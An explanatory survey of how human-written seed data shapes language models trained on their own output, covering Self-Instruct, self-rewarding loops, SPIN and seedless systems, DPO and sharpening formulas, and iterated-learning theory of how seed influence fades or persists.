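# How long human seed data shapes a model that trains on its own output

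## Human seed data and training on a model's own output

A large language model gets most of what it knows from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word across a vast amount of text. Pretraining alone does not make a good assistant, because the model may ramble, repeat itself or fail to stop when asked to do something. Developers therefore usually train it further on examples that people have written or judged. Those examples are slow and costly to make, so researchers have tried starting with a small human set, or none, and having the model write further training examples and learn from those. The human-written demonstrations, or human rankings of answers, at the start of such a process are its *seed*. How long the seed keeps shaping a model that learns mostly from its own text is a separate question from how good the model becomes, although the two are often confused.

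### Demonstrations, rankings and what training does with them

A demonstration is a request with a worked answer. One demonstration in *SELF-INSTRUCT* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) pairs the request "Converting 85 F to Celsius" with the answer "85°F = 29.44°C". To make a ranking, a person orders two or more existing answers to one request, without writing a new one. For the request above, a labeler would rank the reply "29.44°C" above a reply that Fahrenheit is a temperature scale.

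OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern for using both human demonstrations and rankings. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired 40 contractors and gathered demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts and rankings for about 33,000. People preferred the answers of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues cautioned that the model had picked up mostly their labelers' preferences and their own, rather than "human values" at large.

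*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains a model to reproduce demonstrated answers. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the demonstrated answer, so it falls as that answer becomes more likely. The loss doesn't separate an answer's content from its style, so a model that learns to convert temperatures from terse examples also learns to answer tersely.

Rankings need another method. The common one in self-training is *direct preference optimization* (DPO), from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*. It takes pairs, a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l, and minimises

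loss = −log σ( β log[π(w)/ρ(w)] − β log[π(l)/ρ(l)] )

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, ρ is the probability that a frozen *reference model* gives to it, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training usually starts with the two models identical, so both ratios equal 1 and the loss is 0.69. If the model then doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the other, the loss drops to about 0.63 when β is 0.1. The loss depends only on how the model's probabilities have changed relative to the reference model's, and β sets how strongly the method keeps the model close to the reference model.

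The reference is normally the model after SFT. When training runs over many rounds, keeping this reference penalises every later model for moving away from one that learned directly from the seed data. Replacing the reference each round with the latest model penalises only changes since the last round.

Someone or something also has to decide which answer is better. A program can do this where answers are checkable. Elsewhere, researchers often use a reward model, a network that learns from rankings to give each answer a single score, or a language model as a judge. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) has its judge write a short justification and give a score out of five, with points for things like relevance, coverage and clarity.

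### The loop

Put together, these parts make a cycle. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, divides it into acquiring data, selecting data, optimising the model and refining its outputs, with evaluation running throughout. In most published systems the training part comes down to something like this:

1. Generate tasks. The current model, or a fixed helper, writes new requests, sometimes with seed examples in its prompt.
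2. Generate answers. The current model answers each request, often several times.
3. Score the answers, by judge, by program or by a vote among the answers themselves.
4. Select. Filters throw out duplicates and malformed text, and keep either the best answers or pairs of better and worse ones.
5. Train on what is left, with SFT, DPO or reinforcement learning.
6. Go back to step 1 with the new model.

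One pass through steps 1 to 5 is a *round*, or iteration.

*Self-instruction* relies mainly on the first two steps. A model writes new tasks and answers from a few human examples and then trains on them. In the version by Wang and colleagues, filters select what the model trains on, but nothing grades the answers. *Self-rewarding* adds grading at step 3. The model scores its own answers and is then trained to prefer the ones it scored higher.

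*Self-play* covers two rather different designs. The term comes from games, and *SPADE* (2026), a paper on self-play in synthetic environments, traces the idea from a 1990s backgammon program to AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi and Go without any human games. Board games have rules that settle who won, and language mostly does not, so each design needs a substitute. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) use the seed data as the substitute in SPIN, the method they present in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*. The model learns to prefer the seed's answer to whatever an earlier copy of itself produced.

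In the other design, one copy of a model sets problems and another solves them. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes several such systems, in which both roles begin as the same pretrained model. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) uses a single model for both roles, with a special prompt that switches it from solving problems to setting them. The setter's reward keeps the problems useful. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which uses coding problems, the setter gets no reward for a problem that the solver always or never gets right. For other problems, its reward rises with the solver's failure rate.

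### Loops with a human seed and loops without one

Absolute Zero has no seed in the sense used here. Its training starts from a pretrained model and instructions, and a Python interpreter checks the answers. Several later systems try to train without a seed on open-ended requests, where an interpreter can't check the answers. In *G-Zero* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), one model writes a question and a hint. A second model answers with and without the hint, and the hinted answer counts as the better one. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge alongside the model that writes the questions and the model that answers them.

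| Loop | Human examples at the start | What makes an answer count as good |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct (Wang and colleagues) | 175 tasks with answers | No grading, only filters |
| Self-rewarding (Yuan and colleagues) | 3,200 demonstrations, plus human rankings for the judging examples | The model's own score |
| SPIN (Chen and colleagues) | 50,000 prompts with answers (see below) | The dataset's answer always wins |
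| Absolute Zero (Zhao and colleagues) | None | A Python interpreter |
| G-Zero (Huang and colleagues) | None | The hinted answer wins |
| J-Zero (Chu and colleagues) | None for the setter and solver | A reward model that keeps training |

Chen and colleagues describe the seed answers in their SPIN experiments as human, but the answers come from UltraChat, a dataset of dialogues made with OpenAI's models. The seed data therefore reflects human writing only indirectly.

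"Zero data" tends to mean zero data inside the loop. The judge in J-Zero starts as an off-the-shelf reward model from the family introduced in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025). That family was trained on 26 million preference pairs, curated by a mixture of human checking and model judges that followed human preferences, so human rankings enter the loop through the judge. One of the two G-Zero runs starts from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been through instruction training.

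A prompt is also a kind of human input. The G-Zero prompt lists the types of request to write and includes an instruction to limit mathematics, reasoning or logic to roughly one request in six at most. In the first-round training pool for the other G-Zero run, mathematics made up 9.6 percent and advice 30.2 percent. This fits the instruction, but doesn't show how much the instruction affected the mix.

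*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) is the most extreme case described here, because it uses no human text even in pretraining. A randomly initialised model learns from the output of programs that a second model proposes, and its predictions of natural data improve steadily with more computing power. In every other loop described here, the model has learned a great deal from human writing before the first round, and that earlier learning, rather than the seed data, could explain what the model later does.

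### Seed influence

*Seed influence* at a given round therefore has to be defined counterfactually, as how much the model would differ if the loop had started from a different seed. Suppose we measure the share of the model's new tasks that concern cooking. The seed's influence on that share is the gap between M(t, S), the model after t rounds from seed S, and M(t, S′), the model after t rounds from another seed S′ with the same pretrained model, prompts, judge and training settings. Two runs from the same seed will also differ a little because sampling is random, so the gap is evidence of seed influence only if it is larger than that difference.

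A late model's resemblance to its seed data is a poor measure of the seed's influence. The model may resemble the seed because pretraining would have led to the same result anyway, or it may look quite different and still depend on the seed. Seed data can also affect the subjects of generated tasks even when the wording overlaps little. Wang and colleagues found that many of their generated instructions shared little wording with the 175 seed tasks, yet they also note that seed tasks about coding make the model more likely to propose coding tasks.

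Human seed data can influence which topics the loop covers. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*. They had models write 1,000 requests under each of several conditions and compared them with the same 175 seed tasks. They measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct kinds of item a set contains. The seed tasks scored 20.0. With no seed, DeepSeek-V4 scored 12.0 and GPT-5.5 scored 11.1, and different models chose markedly different subjects. All four ways of supplying a seed moved the requests closer to the seed's topics, and prompting with the dataset as a whole raised the score to 29.1. The study measured what models propose when prompted, without any rounds of training, so it shows that the seed has an effect at the start but not how long that effect lasts.

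A seed can also shape the style of a model's answers, including their length, tone, layout and the model's readiness to admit ignorance. Chen and colleagues give an example in which the question is how commuters in Southampton travel. The dataset's answer opens with a disclaimer about having no access to current data. Before self-play, the model gave exact percentages, quite possibly invented. After a round of training, its answer opened with a disclaimer much like the dataset's, though this is a single example.

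Finally, the seed data can shape the standard by which the loop judges answers. Yuan and colleagues built their judging examples by having a model write evaluations and keeping those whose scores agreed with human rankings. The rankers' preferences then affect how the model judges answers to requests they never saw. If they preferred long answers, the model could keep rewarding length well after the original demonstrations had dropped out of training. There is no obvious reason to expect the seed's influence on topics, style and the judging standard to fade at the same speed, so a single figure for that influence could hide large differences.

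### Getting worse and forgetting the seed

The seed's influence on a loop is hard to plot, and test scores are not a reliable substitute. A loop that stalls after three rounds has not necessarily used up its human data, because scores can stall or fall while the seed's influence is as strong as ever. When Chen and colleagues continued SFT on the dataset their model had already learned from, its scores levelled off or even dropped. Every update came straight from the seed, so the seed's influence can hardly have weakened. Scores can also fall in loops that have no seed. In tests by Chu and colleagues, G-Zero and an earlier seedless system called R-Zero both peaked at the second round and then declined.

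The reverse is easiest to see in a constructed case. Two loops learn to convert temperatures, one from chatty cookery questions and the other from terse physics problems, and a program checks every answer. If both end up converting everything correctly, the choice of seed no longer makes any difference to correctness, and quality is at its highest. (One model may still be chattier than the other, which is a reason to keep the three objects apart.)

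In the self-rewarding experiment, only the first model trained directly on the human seed data. The later models trained only on preference pairs made by their predecessors, and the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.94 percent to 15.38 and then 20.44 percent. These results don't show whether the seed data's influence faded, because the later models descend from the first and seed examples still helped to prompt the new tasks.

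Whether the seed's influence lasts or fades matters because the seed is often the only direct human input to the whole process, and it can be tiny. Self-Instruct's authors and their labmates at the University of Washington wrote its 175 seed tasks, and GPT-3 generated 52,445 instructions from them, about 300 for each human-written task. If the influence lasts, the blind spots of a few people in one laboratory may spread much further than they intended. If it fades, the corrections that people put into a seed fade too, and the pretrained model's own leanings take over, along with whatever the judge and the prompts reward. Yu, Mou and colleagues observe that existing self-play systems use the seed as a fixed starting point, without any analysis of how its properties spread through the loop, so for most of them it is hard to tell whether the seed's influence lasts.

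## How seed examples reach later iterations

A seed example can keep affecting a self-training loop long after it has left the training data. It changes the weights that later rounds start from. It may also appear in the prompts that generate new tasks, narrow the range of those tasks, train the judge that chooses between answers, or be reused in every round as the answer that always wins. Some of these five effects happen once and others recur in every round, and a developer can remove one without removing the rest.

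### The weights left by the first fine-tuning

Yuan and colleagues trained three models in sequence, starting from the pretrained Llama 2 70B. M1 was trained by SFT on 3,200 demonstrations and 1,630 examples of judging, both based on Open Assistant, a public set of conversations that people wrote and ranked. M1 then wrote four answers to each new task and scored them. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers to a task became a preference pair, unless their scores tied. M2 started from M1's weights and was trained by DPO on 3,964 of these pairs. M3 started from M2's weights and was trained by DPO on 6,942 pairs that M2 had made in the same way.

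Along this route the seed acts once, but M2 and M3 start from weights it has already changed, and nothing in DPO pulls them back towards the pretrained model. DPO may also help seed habits survive, because its loss depends on the difference between the two answers in a pair. If the seed taught M1 to open every answer with a courteous sentence, both answers in nearly every pair will open that way, and training on the pair will hardly strengthen or weaken the habit. Training can change a habit much more easily if it appears in only some of the answers, because the judge can then prefer answers with or without it.

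To cut the route, a developer would throw away the weights after each round and train the pretrained model afresh.

### Seed examples in prompts

A seed example in a prompt influences the output each time the loop writes a task. Self-Instruct shows this clearly because its generator, GPT-3, stays the same throughout. It starts with a pool of 175 human-written tasks. To get new ones, it shows GPT-3 eight instructions from the pool, six written by humans and two generated earlier, and GPT-3 continues the list. GPT-3 then uses a prompt containing 31 of the seed tasks to label whether each new task is a classification task, meaning one with a small set of possible answers. Another prompt, containing worked seed examples, is used to generate an input and an answer. Tasks that pass the filters join the pool.

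The six-to-two rule kept six of the eight examples in each prompt human-written, and the two generated examples came from earlier prompts of the same kind. By the end, the pool held 52,445 generated instructions, so the seed tasks made up about 0.3 percent of it. If Wang and colleagues had drawn all eight examples at random from that final pool, only about one prompt in 38 would have contained a human example.

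These prompts seem to pass on the form of a task more reliably than they produce correct answers. One of the paper's authors checked 200 generated items and found that 92 percent of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58 percent of the answers were correct and acceptable.

Yuan and colleagues used the same six-to-two recipe but had a separate, fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, write the new tasks. Meta had already trained that model on more than a million human annotations, so human preferences from well outside the seed data also influenced the tasks. Using a separate model was a convenience, since M1, M2 and M3 each produced new instructions in all 30 trials when tested as task writers, although M2 and M3 tended to keep writing and start answering the instructions.

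A developer can stop human examples from reaching later iterations through prompts by taking them out. *SEDI-INSTRUCT* (Kim, Kim and Lee, 2025) does this gradually. It starts with the Self-Instruct seed tasks and scores each one by the fraction of the instructions it helps generate that pass a similarity filter. A task scores 0.84 if 21 of 25 instructions pass. The method then replaces low-scoring tasks in the prompts with generated instructions from the training batches that produced the largest gradients.

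This replacement affects some subjects more than others. The lowest-scoring examples included writing a regular expression and sorting a list of numbers, while explaining thunder and writing a recommendation letter scored near the top. A loop run this way would therefore tend to lose its human examples of technical work first. GPT-3.5 was shown seed tasks when it wrote the replacements, so removing the human text probably weakens the seed's effect long before eliminating it.

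### The range of tasks

A model practices only the tasks that the loop sets, so a seed that leaves out a subject can leave a gap in every later round. How often the seed affects the range of tasks depends on when the loop writes them. Yuan and colleagues had their tasks written in advance, so the seed shaped the range once, and both DPO steps used the stored pool. A loop that writes new tasks from seed examples each round would repeat the effect. SPIN writes no tasks and reuses prompts from its seed dataset, so its range of tasks stays the same.

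Seed tasks encourage new tasks of a similar kind, but a filter can keep out near-copies. Self-Instruct rejects an instruction if its word overlap with any instruction in the pool, including the seed tasks, reaches 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Yuan and colleagues suspect that the range of their seed data limited their results in mathematics, since Open Assistant has few reasoning tasks. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers out of ten, the score for mathematics, code and reasoning rose from 3.83 for M1 to 4.17 for M3, while the score for other subjects rose from 8.55 to 9.10. The gain in mathematics, code and reasoning was smaller in points but larger in proportion to the starting score. The results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, support the suspicion better, because accuracy fell from 60.27 to 57.70 percent. Yuan and colleagues used only one seed, however, and it would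 take a run with a different one to separate the effect of the seed from a general weakness of the method.

Closing this route requires getting tasks from somewhere else, and Yuan and colleagues suggest real users. New questions from the same source as the seed data would help less, because they would probably have the same gaps.

### The trained judge

The seed examples train the judge once, but its scores then determine which answer wins in every later pair. In Yuan and colleagues' system, people contribute to this training only indirectly, because the 1,630 judging examples are machine-written evaluations that agreed with human rankings. The model that wrote them was trained only on the demonstrations, and it gave so many answers a 4 that Yuan and colleagues discarded some of the examples with that score.

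"Self-Rewarding Language Models" tested its judge by measuring how often it ranked two answers in the same order as people had, using held-out rankings from the dataset that supplied the seed examples. The model trained on demonstrations alone agreed with people 65.1 percent of the time. M1, which was also trained on the judging examples, reached 78.7 percent. Two rounds of self-training, with no new human rankings, raised agreement to 80.4 percent in M2 and 81.7 percent in M3. Most of the improvement, 13.6 points, came from the seed judging examples, and self-training added another 3.

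Those three points show that the loop did not drift away from the Open Assistant rankers' standard in two rounds. They are weaker evidence that the seed examples were still shaping the model's judgments. Yuan and colleagues think judging improved because the model became better at following instructions generally, and a generally better model might agree more with any sensible group of people.

People also influence the loop heavily through the wording of the judge's instructions. With a different scoring prompt, which described five grades of quality instead of adding up points, the demonstration-only model's agreement with people was only 26.6 percent. A loop that stops using human rankings can still apply a human-written scoring guide in every round.

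A developer can stop seed examples from influencing later iterations through the judge by using a judge that wasn't trained on them, or a program where answers are checkable. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, reran a self-rewarding loop with an off-the-shelf judge called AutoJ. The 6-billion-parameter version of AutoJ did about as well as self-judging, and the 13-billion-parameter version did clearly better. So the loop needs a competent judge, but that judge doesn't have to learn from the seed examples.

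Freezing the judge holds the seed's standard in place. If the judge trains along with the loop, its faults can grow. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* by deliberately flipping some of a judge's verdicts. In one condition, the verdicts at the start matched GPT-5's 72.1 percent of the time. After an identical first update, answer quality fell a further 12.8 points by the third round when the judge kept training, and 0.1 points when it was frozen. A quirk that a judge picks up from its seed might spread similarly, though Zhu and colleagues flipped verdicts at random and did not compare seeds.

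### Human answers as the preferred side

SPIN brings the seed back most directly, because the dataset's own answers win every comparison in every round. For each prompt, Chen and colleagues take the dataset's answer y and an answer y′ from last round's model. They then train the new model to minimise

loss = log(1 + e^(−z)), where z = λ log[p(y)/pₜ(y)] − λ log[p(y′)/pₜ(y′)]

Here p is the probability the new model gives to an answer, and pₜ is the probability last round's model gave to it. This is the DPO loss with λ in place of β, the dataset's answer always preferred, and last round's model as the reference.

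Chen and colleagues also work out that a perfect update would make the new probability of an answer proportional to pₜ × (p_data/pₜ)^(1/λ), where pₜ is the model's current probability for that answer and p_data is how often it appears in the dataset. If a question has two possible answers, and the first appears 80 percent of the time in the dataset, a model that starts at 50 percent with λ set to 2 moves to about 67 percent, then 74, then 77. Each round halves the remaining distance to the dataset's probability, measured in log odds, so the starting model's influence fades and the dataset's grows. The real experiments used a λ of 0.1 in the early rounds, at which a perfect update would overshoot, so the formula is a better guide to the direction of training than to the path their model took.

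Once the model matches the dataset, y and y′ come from the same distribution, so any pair is as likely as the same pair with the winner and loser swapped. The updates from individual pairs then cancel on average, the loss stays at log 2 (about 0.69), and the model stops changing. Someone watching only test scores would see a plateau, although this is when the seed data has shaped the model's answers most completely.

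The average score over six benchmarks rose from 58.14 before SPIN to 60.80, 62.12, 62.97 and 63.16 over four rounds, so the gains shrank from 2.66 points to 0.19. Chen and colleagues take this to mean that the model had reached its limit. But they also cut the peak learning rate to a fifth for the last two rounds and raised λ from 0.1 to 5 for the final one. Either change would make the gains smaller even if the model's outputs still differed noticeably from the dataset.

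Repeated training on seed answers does not guarantee improvement either. When Wang, Wang and colleagues ran SPIN on Llama 3.1 8B with other data, the model's length-corrected win rate went from 8.73 percent to 5.63, 7.09, 4.97 and then 8.93. Self-rewarding raised the same starting model to 19.92 percent. They attribute the difference partly to SPIN's preferred answers being fixed, which limits how good those answers can be. Seed answers stop reaching later iterations this way once a loop takes its preferred answers from the model, as self-rewarding does.

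### Why the share of human data is a poor guide

The human share of the training data is an imperfect measure of the seed's influence. In Yuan and colleagues' loop, the seed has 3,200 + 1,630 = 4,830 items and the two later steps add 3,964 + 6,942 = 10,906 pairs, so human items make up 4,830 of the 15,736 used in all the steps leading to M3, or about 31 percent.

| Model | Data in this training step | Human share of this step | Human share of all data so far | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Agreement with human rankings |
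|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 4,830 seed items | 100% | 100% | 9.94% | 78.7% |
| M2 | 3,964 self-made pairs | 0% | 55% | 15.38% | 80.4% |
| M3 | 6,942 self-made pairs | 0% | 31% | 20.44% | 81.7% |

The win rates are based on GPT-4's judgments, and longer answers may explain part of their rise. In direct comparisons, M3 beat M2 47.7 percent of the time and lost 12.5 percent of the time.

The human share of M3's data is 31 percent by one count, 20 percent if the machine-written judging examples don't count as human, and zero if only the last training step matters. None of these figures measures the seed's influence, meaning how different M3 would be with another seed. Items don't all move the weights equally. For example, the peak learning rate in the SFT step was 5.5 times the one in the DPO steps. More importantly, seed items help determine which later items exist.

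Yuan and colleagues ran the loop again without the 1,630 judging examples, which make up about a tenth of all the items in the full run. Starting from the same number of new tasks, the loop yielded 541 pairs for its first DPO step instead of 3,964, and 429 for the next instead of 6,942. The untrained judge sometimes failed to give a score in the required format, and the scores it did give were usually 4, so most of the candidate pairs were tied and had to be discarded.

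Before any self-training, the judging examples made almost no difference to how well the model answered. M1 won 30.5 percent of its comparisons with the model trained without them and lost 30.9 percent. A gap opened in the next round and widened in the one after that, so the effect of these examples grew while their share of the data fell. The experiment removed the judging examples instead of replacing them with another group's, so it shows that the loop needed some such examples, but a different 1,630 might have worked just as well.

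In every round of SPIN, half of the answers in the training pairs come from the seed dataset, but the average update they produce shrinks to zero as the model's own answers become more like them.

### Continuing from the last weights or starting again

Both SPIN and the self-rewarding loop continue from the last round's weights. In Self-Instruct, Wang and colleagues instead generate the whole dataset first and then fine-tune the original GPT-3 on it once. The model that generated the data had never trained on the seed examples, so they could not affect generation through its weights, and any influence they had through the prompts could be passed on only in the generated text.

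A loop could restart each round from the pretrained model and train it only on the newest data. Suppose the seed teaches a model to answer temperature conversions tersely, and the next round poses only cookery questions. A loop that continues training the same model may well keep the terse conversions, since nothing in that round bears on them directly. A restarted loop will lose them unless the cookery answers are terse too. Restarting should therefore remove only the seed influence that the generated text doesn't carry. The seed can also affect later rounds if the prompts still contain seed examples or a seed-trained judge still picks the answers.

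None of the three papers compares restarting from the same seed with continuing, so it is uncertain how much the choice matters in practice. Yuan and colleagues tried one variant that avoids their chain of DPO steps. They added 11,254 self-made answers with perfect scores to the seed set and used SFT on the mixture. This did no better than training on the seed demonstrations alone, with 29 percent wins against 30. But the experiment also changed the training method and dropped the rejected answers, so it doesn't isolate the effect of restarting.

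### What newer self-rewarding systems do with their seeds

Later systems differ considerably in how much of the seed they keep. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, notes that many self-trained judges still rely on a supervised start, human-written prompts, or a human-designed judging format. One of its examples, Self-Taught Evaluators, needs no human rankings but begins with human-written instructions. *Self-Rewarding PPO* (2025) also needs no rankings and aligns a model using only demonstrations.

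Wang, Wang and colleagues keep both kinds of seed, with 5,000 demonstrations and 1,871 judging examples. GPT-4o wrote the evaluations in the judging examples, and the researchers again kept those that matched existing ratings. In every round, the model trained directly on the seed also answers the new questions alongside the current model, and the lowest-scoring answer from either becomes the rejected one. This change alone raised the final length-corrected win rate from 19.92 to 25.73 percent. The seed-trained model thus serves mainly as a source of answers to move away from, and its influence could last for many rounds even as the current model grows less like it.

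Zhu and colleagues take only the questions from their datasets. People still set the range of tasks in such a loop, but they don't supply any of the answers the model trains on.

In *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyse a loop without a trained judge, where an answer's reward is the log of the probability that the current model gives it. They prove that dependence on the quality of the starting model fades exponentially with the number of rounds. That reward contains no separate human standard, so the proof doesn't cover a loop like Yuan and colleagues', in which a judge trained on human rankings chooses the winners.

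## When theory says seed influence fades and when it persists

Theories differ on how long a seed's influence lasts. Work on how languages pass between generations predicts that the influence of the starting point fades along a chain of learners. Work on *sharpening*, which is training that makes a model's most likely answers even more likely, predicts that a slight difference at the start can grow until it determines the outcome. Both results hold under their own assumptions: the first assumes that learners start every round with the same beliefs, while the second assumes that they start with what the previous round produced.

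### Learners who forget the first language

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, studied *iterated learning*, in which each person learns a language from someone who learned it the same way. Every learner in their model starts with the same *prior*, which gives the probability of each possible language before the learner hears any sentences. The learner hears some sentences, updates the prior by Bayes' rule, picks a language at random according to the updated probabilities, and produces the sentences that the next learner hears. Griffiths and Kalish proved that as the number of learners grows, the chance that the last one speaks a given language approaches that language's prior probability, whatever the first learner heard.

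The core of the proof is short. Write P(h) for the prior probability of language h, and P(d|h) for the probability that a speaker of h produces the sentences d. Suppose a learner already speaks each language with exactly its prior probability. Sentences d then turn up with probability P(d), the average of P(d|h) over the prior. The next learner picks language h with probability

Σ P(h|d) P(d) = Σ P(d|h) P(h) = P(h), summed over all possible d

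The first step is Bayes' rule, and the second holds because the probabilities P(d|h) add up to 1. So a chain that matches the prior keeps matching it. By a standard theorem, the chain converges to this state from any start, provided every language can eventually lead to every other and the chain doesn't simply cycle. The first data lose their influence because they enter only once and the prior is applied again in every round.

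The closest counterpart in self-training is a loop that restarts each round from the same pretrained model, with pretraining as the prior. Suppose such a loop can settle on terse answers or chatty ones, and its prior gives terse answers a probability of 0.75. Each round passes on one answer. With probability 0.6 that answer shows which habit produced it, and the next model copies the habit. Otherwise the answer is something like a bare number, which fits either habit, and the next model falls back on its prior. If the current model is terse with probability p, the next one is terse with probability

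0.6p + 0.4 × 0.75

| Round | Probability of terse, from a terse seed | Probability of terse, from a chatty seed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.08 |

The gap between the two runs is the seed influence. The prior contributes the same amount to both, so it cancels, and each round multiplies the gap by 0.6. About 8 percent is left after five rounds. The half-life, the number of rounds it takes for the influence to halve, is log 0.5 / log 0.6, or about 1.4 rounds.

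Training a neural network is arguably more like choosing the most probable hypothesis than like sampling one. Griffiths and Kalish analysed that case too, and there the result depends on more than the prior. In the terse-or-chatty loop, every ambiguous answer then makes the next model terse, so a chatty loop has a 40 percent chance of turning terse each round and a terse loop never turns back. The seed's influence still fades, with the gap between the two runs multiplied by 0.6 each round, but both runs end up terse with probability 1 instead of the prior's 0.75.

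### How much each round passes on

Forgetting happens in this model only because some answers could have come from either habit. If every answer revealed the habit behind it, every later model would keep the first model's habit. Griffiths and Kalish call a language that a chain can enter but never leave a "sink".

Larger samples have almost the same effect. Suppose a chatty model opens three in four answers with a courteous sentence, a terse model opens one in four that way, and the prior still favours the terse model by three to one. If each round passes on one answer, the gap between seeds shrinks by 80 percent a round. With ten answers, it shrinks by about 15 percent a round. For a hundred answers, *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning* (Chazelle and Wang, 2016) gives an inequality implying that the gap takes more than 100,000 rounds to halve.

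Published loops pass on thousands of answers a round. This kind of forgetting should therefore hardly touch a habit that shows in a large share of them, even though the theorem guarantees that the habit's origin will stop mattering eventually. It could act quickly on something rare, such as the way a model handles a subject that comes up once in a thousand tasks. (Real models also choose among far more than two habits, which makes any one of them harder to pin down from the same data.)

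Chazelle and Wang's main result is that the first language can survive forever if the samples grow slowly. With a fixed sample size, each round carries the same small risk of losing the language, and over enough rounds a loss becomes almost certain. They show that the risks add up to less than a chosen limit ε if round t passes on

(4/d²) × ln(nt / εp)

examples, where n is the number of possible languages, p is the prior probability of the first one, and d measures how far it is from its nearest rival on a scale from 0 to 1. For the courteous-opening example d is 0.5. Keeping a chatty start with 95 percent probability would take about 81 answers in round 1, 118 in round 10 and 155 in round 100. Each tenfold increase in the number of rounds adds only 37 answers.

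Seed influence is easy to erase in practice when each round passes on very little. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, told GPT-4 a man's age and had it predict how long he would live. They drew a new age at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan, put it in the next prompt, and repeated this for 12 rounds. For this task and each of several similar ones, they ran 100 chains from scattered starting values. They estimated that the chains settled within 1 to 11 rounds, with lifespans taking 2 and film revenues 11. Similarly, Kalish (2007) reports that a chain of people learning mathematical functions from one another converged on the learners' own leanings, as the theory predicts.

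GPT-4's weights never changed in these chains, so its prior was the same in every round. Most of the self-training loops described so far start each round from the previous round's weights, so the model's prior changes during training and has already been partly shaped by the seed data.

### A remainder that replay never lets go

*Replay*, which means putting the original seed examples back into later rounds, changes the long-run result even when the prior stays fixed. In the terse-or-chatty loop, suppose each round's answer comes from the seed with probability r and from the current model otherwise. If D is the gap between the two runs as a share of the original gap, then

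next D = 0.6 × [(1 − r) × D + r]

The gap stops shrinking when the next D equals the current one, which happens at

D = 0.6r / (0.4 + 0.6r)

With 10 percent replay, 17 percent of the gap is left after five rounds, compared with 8 percent without replay, and the gap eventually levels off at 13 percent. With 50 percent replay, it levels off at 43 percent. If a loop keeps a share k of the gap each round without replay, then with a replay fraction r the lasting remainder is kr / (1 − k + kr). When k is 0.9, 10 percent replay leaves a lasting 47 percent of the gap. A little replay therefore has its largest lasting effect in loops where the gap would shrink slowly anyway.

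Including seed examples in the prompts, or using a frozen judge trained on the seed data, would also reintroduce the seed's influence every round. The effect may not be linear, but there is no reason to expect it to fade.

### Sharpening

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, proposed sharpening as an explanation of how a model can improve without outside feedback. They observed that models are often better at judging answers than at writing them. The simplest score for an answer is the log-probability the model itself gives it, which can be a useful signal. When they sampled answers to competition mathematics problems from a small model, Phi-3.5-Mini, the correct ones had noticeably higher log-probabilities than the wrong ones.

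The effect of training on that signal can be worked out exactly. Let π be the current model's probability for an answer and q the next model's. The next model earns a reward of log π for each answer and pays a penalty for moving away from the reference model, which here is the current model. Training therefore maximises

Σ q log π − (1/β) Σ q log(q/π)

where the sums run over all possible answers. A larger β means a weaker penalty here, the reverse of its role in the DPO loss. Multiplying everything by β leaves the best q unchanged, and the terms then combine into

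Σ q log( π^(1+β) / q )

A sum of this form is largest when q is proportional to the numerator, so the exact update raises every probability to the power 1 + β and rescales the results to add up to 1. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (Tomihari and Sato, 2026) derives the same result with β as the weight of the penalty, which makes the power 1 + 1/β. The two versions agree when β is 1.

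Suppose a question has three possible answers and β is 1, so each round squares the probabilities. With seed A, the model slightly favours answer 1. Seed B swaps the probabilities of answers 1 and 2.

| Round | Seed A: answers 1, 2 and 3 | Seed B: answers 1, 2 and 3 | Gap on answer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500, 0.300, 0.200 | 0.300, 0.500, 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.658, 0.237, 0.105 | 0.237, 0.658, 0.105 | 0.421 |
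| 2 | 0.866, 0.112, 0.022 | 0.112, 0.866, 0.022 | 0.753 |
| 3 | 0.983, 0.017, 0.001 | 0.017, 0.983, 0.001 | 0.966 |

A much smaller difference would take longer to grow, but only an exact tie would stop it from growing. If one seed started the first two answers at 0.41 and 0.39 and the other swapped them, the gap between the seeds on answer 1 would go from 2 points to 92 in six rounds.

### Majority votes and whole solutions

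Many loops reward agreement instead of log-probability. The model answers a question many times, and each answer that matches the most common result earns a reward. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, prove that this training also converges on the starting model's most common answer. With β as the penalty weight, an exact update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). If β is 1 and the majority answer starts at 40 percent, three updates raise it to 64, 83 and then 93 percent. The proof assumes that the majority answer stays the same from round to round, which requires enough samples to identify it reliably.

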